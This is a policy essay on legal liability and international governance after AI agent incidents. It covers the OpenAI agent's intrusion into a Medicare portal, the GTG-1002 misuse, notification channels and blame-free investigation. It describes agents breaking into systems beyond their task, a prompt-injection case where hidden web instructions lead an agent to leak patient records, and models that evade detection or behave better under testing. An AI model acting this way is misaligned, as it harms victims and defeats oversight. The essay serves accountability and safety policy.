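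Consumer and privacy laws cover even less of the case. Consumer law mainly protects customers, and Services Australia hadn't bought anything from OpenAI. Consumer law also forbids misleading statements in business, so a company could be liable if it had assured the public that its experimental agents could not reach outside systems. Privacy law protects personal information, and the agent apparently accessed none. If it had opened patient records, Australia's data breach rules would have required the agency holding them to notify the patients. Product liability laws like the EU's compensate individuals, so they would not help a government agency.

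### Fault in the company as a whole

Australia's Criminal Code partly allows for cases where a company has behaved badly but nobody in it knew enough to be guilty. A court can attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaking the law. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI's staff launched the agent and that a habit of ignoring escapes led to the breach. This argument would be novel, and the prosecutor would have to show that the culture tolerated illegal access. Showing that the company was disorganised would not be enough.

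The government's review recommended that officials consider a simpler route, a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which quotes the review, the offence would apply when an AI model "engages in harmful conduct" and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

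Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. If someone working for a company bribes a foreign official for its benefit, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any director knew. But bribery is already defined as a crime, while "harmful conduct" by an AI model has no such definition. Opening some health statistics may not qualify, and Albanese called the direct implications of the breach minor. He did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether it would have broken the proposed laws. Edison notes that the government has also not said how much a company must have known or how careless it must have been.

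The suggested wording does not distinguish malfunction from misuse either. Anthropic developed a model that attacked about 30 organisations, so it too might have to show that it had taken reasonable steps, even though its users had deceived the model. This seems right in principle, since a developer can take precautions against both problems. But Anthropic would need to detect dishonest customers, while OpenAI would need to restrict and monitor its own experiments.

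The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that fines cannot deter such wealthy companies and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. David Shoebridge, a Greens politician, called the package a surrender to the technology industry because the government had only agreed to *consider* the strictest measures, according to Qubit. Walsh is probably right about fines, but the threat of prison also gives executives a reason to keep quiet about breaches, and nobody outside OpenAI had noticed this one. The review recommends exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents promptly. A law could protect the report itself and still punish a company that hides a breach.

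### An agent hijacked by hidden instructions

Suppose a criminal hides instructions on a medical supplier's web page. A hospital's AI agent reads the page while ordering bandages, follows the instructions and sends patient records to the criminal. As with GTG-1002, a person wanted the records, knew that taking them was unauthorised and substantially contributed to the theft. Computer-crime law can treat the agent as the criminal's tool, even though it belongs to the hospital.

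The same event is a malfunction for the hospital and the developer, because the agent treated a stranger's text as an instruction. Neither intended the theft, but either might have been negligent. Developers have known about this weakness for years, and an agent that orders bandages does not need to see patient records. The police may have to close the case if they cannot find the criminal, but a regulator could still require the hospital to reduce the agent's access.

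A company whose agent misbehaved without outside interference would also have a reason to claim that someone had hijacked it. To check this claim, an investigator would need a copy of everything the agent read before it acted. A web page can change within minutes, so a log that recorded only the page's address might be useless.

### A user who does not ask how

Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to get a competitor's price list by Friday, whatever it takes, and the agent breaks into the competitor's computers. The manager ordered the result but never mentioned a break-in.

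Under the Australian Code, people intend a result if they mean to bring it about or know that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". If the manager knows from experience that the agent breaks into computers when it can't find something, she intends the break-in, even if she would have preferred another method. If she only suspects that it might, she is at most reckless, and the basic access offence does not cover her.

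American courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court required that a person believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A manager who switches off the agent's activity log because she expects to find a break-in might meet this test, but one who has never heard of agents breaking into anything would not.

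OpenAI was less to blame in June than the manager, because its request was ordinary and included no hint that the agent should break rules. But a developer that rewards agents for finishing tasks without checking how they do it has a similar problem on a larger scale. OpenAI also now knows that a harmless research question can end with an agent inside a government server, so it would find it harder to call another such breach unforeseeable.

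### A government that blames a malfunction

In March 2022, an Indian missile landed in Pakistan. India said that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India conducted its own. Five months later, India dismissed three air force officers and blamed the launch on departures from standard procedures. Nobody died, and the launch was probably an accident, but India had blamed the equipment before it finished investigating.

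A government caught spying with AI agents could likewise claim that a research agent had escaped. The claim would be more believable after 2026, because several companies have had agents escape. The victim would want to see the agent's instructions, but the government would control those records and could withhold or forge them.

The victim could learn more from evidence that the government does not control, such as the choice of targets. An agent researching medical spending has an obvious reason to visit a Medicare portal. It is much harder to think of a harmless task that would lead an agent into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, as in GTG-1002. Another clue is whether the government later uses what the agent took. A government whose agent really escaped could also warn the victim quickly, help it close the weakness and answer its questions. None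 of this is conclusive, since a spy agency can fake an apology, and OpenAI's month of silence shows that a company can behave suspiciously after a real accident.

The victim's chances of learning what the attackers told the model to do also depend on who ran the model. GTG-1002's operators used a commercial service, so Anthropic had records that the operators could not alter. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, there might have been no independent record of their instructions.

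Even a true claim of malfunction would not necessarily free a government from responsibility. Under the international law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for the acts of its own agencies, and many of its obligations do not depend on intent. It can plead *force majeure*, an event beyond its control that made compliance impossible, but not if its own conduct caused the situation. A government that built an agent, gave it internet access and failed to monitor it would struggle to use that defence.

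## Proposals for international notification, investigation and supervision

Australia learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal because OpenAI chose to report it. No treaty required the company or the American government to warn anyone. Various proposals would give countries ways to warn each other about AI incidents, investigate them and supervise the companies that build the most capable models. So far, the United States and China have agreed to set up only a channel for warnings and a forum for talks.

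### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed both agreements the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

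The two accounts differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to use this term, which President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". China calls it the AI Dialogue, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Neither account defines an incident or limits the channel to malfunctions.

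The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea of a channel between the two countries to a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California. When officials met in Switzerland the following year, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The two countries did agree in late 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in a channel revived in spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

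China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a dispute over tariffs or chips might interrupt the dialogue.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). A week later, it was still not public who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

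It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen the week before, and Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement he described.

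### What countries must report after a nuclear accident

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a natural model for international notification of AI malfunctions. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not warn other countries. They found out two days later, after radiation set off an alarm at a nuclear plant in Sweden. Governments adopted the Convention that September.

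A country must immediately notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The IAEA then passes on the warning. The country must report the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility involved, and the known or assumed cause. It must also describe the release, the weather that may carry it and any measures to protect people nearby.

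Much of this would suit AI. A country must give the warning before it knows the cause, even if a release is only likely. Each country also names a contact point in advance, so nobody has to search for the right official during an emergency.

The trigger would suit AI less well than nuclear accidents. Any country can measure radiation, which usually becomes less dangerous with distance. An AI agent can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one nearby, and may leave no trace that a third country could detect. Governments also license and inspect nuclear plants. A government may not know that an agent has escaped from a company's test, and the company may not know either, as was the case with OpenAI in July.

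A notification trigger for AI incidents has to depend on what the system did or what damage it caused. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

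The Medicare intrusion would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo's test would produce earlier warnings, but perhaps so many that officials stopped treating them as urgent. Chan's would filter out trivial cases, but the warning might arrive after the hospital had closed. A compromise could cover likely harm as well as actual harm, as the nuclear Convention does. A government would then report an agent that had got into a hospital's control systems, or one its developer could not stop, without waiting for damage.

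Triolo also points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The EU's two-day deadline for reporting disrupted infrastructure would be far too slow for a channel meant to prevent a military crisis.

### An agent in the power grid

Suppose an American company tests an agent by asking it to forecast electricity demand in China. The agent breaks into a Chinese grid operator's control centre to get better data than public websites offer. The operator's engineers see that an unknown program has opened a switch and cut off power to 200,000 people. They trace the connection to rented servers in Virginia.

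The engineers have reason to fear a larger blackout, since an attacker planning one might try a single switch first. China might respond by breaking into the servers, and American officials could mistake that for an unprovoked attack. US agencies have similar suspicions about China. In 2024, they said that a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon had hidden in American energy and water networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied this.

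If the channel worked, Chinese officials could send the server addresses by 2.20 a.m. American officials would ask the cloud provider which company had rented the servers, and that company would stop the agent and preserve its records. By 4 a.m. the American officials could reply with the company's name, the instruction the agent had received and a list of every system it had entered.

The list would probably help most, because the engineers could check it against their own records and use it to secure the grid. They could also check whether the intrusion had stopped. They could not verify the instruction, and a government could forge one to pass off an attack as a malfunction. But to make the lie convincing, the government would have to stop the attack and reveal every system it had entered, and it would lose most of what it had gained.

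This assumes American officials can quickly find out whose agent it is and are willing to tell China what an unreleased American model can do. It also assumes each side knows what to expect from the other. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice or common understanding of how to respond, so one could misread a technical event as an attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

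### Investigating crashes without assigning blame

A quick warning might prevent retaliation, but it would not explain why the agent entered the grid. Civil aviation has a well-established international system for investigating accidents and incidents, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability".

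Pilots and mechanics are more likely to admit mistakes if investigators will not use what they say to punish them, and a mistake that one airline hides may kill another airline's passengers. Annex 13 therefore keeps investigations separate from court proceedings and restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings.

The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries where the airline is based and where the manufacturer designed and built the aircraft can send representatives and must supply relevant information on request. An authority that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to explain what it will do, though it can decline to act.

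Investigators can begin before they know whether a crash was accidental. If they later suspect sabotage, they must inform the security authorities. Under a similar system for AI, Australia could have led an inquiry into the Medicare intrusion with American investigators taking part, and the United States would have had to share relevant information. In practice, much of what Australia knows came from OpenAI.

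### What AI investigators would need to see

Airliners carry flight recorders because regulators require them. No international rule requires AI developers to keep equivalent records. Investigators would need at least the following:

- A sealed copy of the exact model, with its instructions, settings and tools.
- A complete log of what the agent read, wrote and did, stored where the agent cannot alter it. Some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face breach were spoofed.
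- Records from the victim and the cloud provider, so that investigators can check the company's own logs.
- Training and management records, including how the company rewarded its agents and what staff did about earlier warnings.

With a sealed copy of the model, AI investigators could try to reproduce an incident, which aviation investigators cannot do with the same aircraft. They could give the model the same task 1,000 times and count how often it broke into a computer system. They could then change one factor, for example by making an impossible task possible, and see whether the rate fell. The results would be less useful if the model recognised that it was being tested and behaved better.

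Giving investigators access to a model also increases the risk of theft, and a stolen model could be valuable and dangerous. Investigators might therefore have to work inside the company or at a secure site. The United States is unlikely to let Chinese officials examine one of its most capable models, so an inquiry into the power grid incident might need specialists from a third country that both governments trust.

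### Whether blame-free inquiry shields companies

A blame-free inquiry might benefit AI companies too much, because they could present their cooperation as accountability while the evidence stayed out of court. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, accusing developers of seeking regulation to escape liability. It also quotes Bessent refusing a lab's request to take liability "off our hands". Neither man was discussing accident investigation, but their complaint would apply to an inquiry that replaced lawsuits.

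An aviation accident can lead to lawsuits as well as an inquiry. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators looked for the causes. Boeing separately agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the American regulator, and victims' families sued the company. American law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of damages trials, but lawyers can gather their own evidence.

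Lawyers would find it harder to gather evidence in a case about an AI agent than in one about an air crash. A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage and radar tracks, while an AI developer may hold nearly all the evidence. If the developer gave its logs only to a confidential inquiry, victims might have no evidence to use in court. A better rule would protect what employees tell investigators but leave the logs and internal documents available to courts. An engineer could then explain to investigators why she had ignored a warning, and a victim could still use the warning as evidence against the company.

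UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His argument for more accountability is compatible with Annex 13, because blame-free investigation is only one part of aviation safety. Regulators also have to approve an aircraft before it can carry passengers.

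### The Security Council meeting and the 22 signatories

Several governments want similar advance supervision for AI. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France, which held the Council's presidency, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which is a concern about misuse rather than malfunction.

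The invited speakers also discussed malfunction. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio described agents that acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, and called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted rapid incident reporting, along with common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for evaluating advanced models.

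Two days before the meeting, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Under its proposals, companies would accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments would share reports of serious safety incidents and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

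News reports usually describe the Call as a declaration by 22 countries, but ABC Color's *Guterres respalda iniciativa de Finlandia y Noruega para reforzar el control* (2026) refers to Finland, Norway and 20 other "countries and institutions", perhaps because the president of the European Commission was among the supporters. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya also backed it. The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland did not, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The Call includes no request to slow down AI development.

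Stubb would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN system, but the IAEA is a less helpful model for malfunction than for misuse. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, which is a form of misuse. It has much weaker powers over accidents. Its safety standards are mostly advisory, and its experts generally review a plant's safety only when the country invites them. An AI body that copied the IAEA closely would be strict about weapons but fairly lenient with a company that could not control its agents.

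Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked for a multilateral framework by next year, backed by independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). He repeated the request to the Security Council the next day. "Oversight" could mean anything from publishing reports to inspecting companies. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to settle what it means.

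No government appears to have started negotiations on an institution since September. The UN's next large meeting on the subject is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027, according to UN News.

### The precautionary argument

Supporters of early supervision can appeal to a precautionary argument. A well-known version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is that governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

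The case for requiring AI developers to show that a system is safe, rather than requiring critics to prove that it is dangerous, rests on the possibility that a loss of control would be permanent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely this is, as the UN panel acknowledged. Governments usually learn from accidents and then change the rules, but they could not do so after a permanent loss of control. They can, however, end a delay in development whenever they choose. Altman similarly told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe.

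Delay also causes harm, some of it irreversible, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. Amodei told the same meeting about a discovery that might lead to new gene therapies. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because regulation also carries risks, so the principle would forbid both the technology and its regulation.

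A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. If a global catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a year of stricter testing would cost $500 billion in lost benefits, the testing would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point to be worthwhile. Nobody knows whether it would. People who think human extinction is far worse than any financial loss would accept a much smaller reduction.

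The precautionary argument seems strongest for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as naming a contact point or preserving logs. It is weaker for a global body that licenses AI models, because such a body might be hard to abolish if it worked badly. The argument also applies better to loss of control than to reliability failures, which regulators can usually correct afterwards.

### Why the Trump administration is opposed

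The Trump administration rejects international supervision of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control and global governance by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. At the September 2026 meeting, he warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" but also that "we have to watch" the technology, VOA reported.

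The administration gave its reasons in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which objected that international efforts often promote "burdensome regulations" and are increasingly open to Chinese influence, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The administration would rather spread American standards by exporting American technology.

An international AI body could supervise national regulators without deciding which models may be released. ICAO, for example, audits national aviation authorities but does not certify aircraft. A similar AI body could check whether each country's regulator was competent and independent, and leave decisions about particular models to that regulator. This could address the reasonable concern about influence, since China might vote for commercial reasons if it had a vote on whether an American company may release a model. The United States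 would first need a regulator with real powers. Its September agreement with AI executives focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times.

The administration is also less hostile to cooperation than its speeches suggest. It agreed to the incident channel, and Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's foreign ministry said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)), but China may still refuse to open its own laboratories to inspectors.

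### Which proposals would also address misuse

Most of the proposals could help with both malfunction and misuse, but in different ways.

| Proposal | Use against malfunction | Use against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Explains an accident before the other country retaliates | Warns about criminals, but a state will not report its own attack |
| Shared incident reports | Show that the same model is failing in several countries | Show that attackers are using a new method |
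| Testing before deployment | Looks for errors and unwanted tendencies | Looks for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons |
| Blame-free investigation | Finds out why a system failed | Little use against the culprit |
| Ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | None | Gives countries a common rule to enforce |

Blame-free investigation mainly suits cases of malfunction, because leniency makes sense only for people who did not mean to cause harm. It would be absurd to offer it to the operators of GTG-1002, but it could still let Anthropic's engineers explain how those operators got past Claude's safeguards.

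### The research these proposals depend on

Several of the proposals depend on technical methods that are not yet reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what researchers should work on first. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It is a research agenda and does not endorse any treaty or institution that governments have proposed.

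Notification depends on knowing whose agent caused the problem. One of the document's ten principles for managing agents is *traceable identity*, which would let the engineers at the Chinese grid operator link the unknown program to a company. Tracing will be hardest with open-weight models. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these are only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, so an agent like the one in the example might soon run on a computer that no developer monitors.

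Investigation depends on two other principles, *auditability* and *legibility*, which concern whether people can reconstruct and understand what an agent did. Casper and Mindermann warn that methods for systems with many agents are immature, and the Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents.

Supervision depends on tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, so an inspector would have to check the overseeing system as well. Casper and Mindermann list ways to check such systems among their priorities.

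The 2026 edition also gives more weight to *societal resilience*, meaning preparation for failures and misuse that nobody prevents. For example, a grid operator that can quickly return to manual control is safer whether an AI agent entered its systems by accident or on someone's orders.

Governments can act before all this research is done. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.
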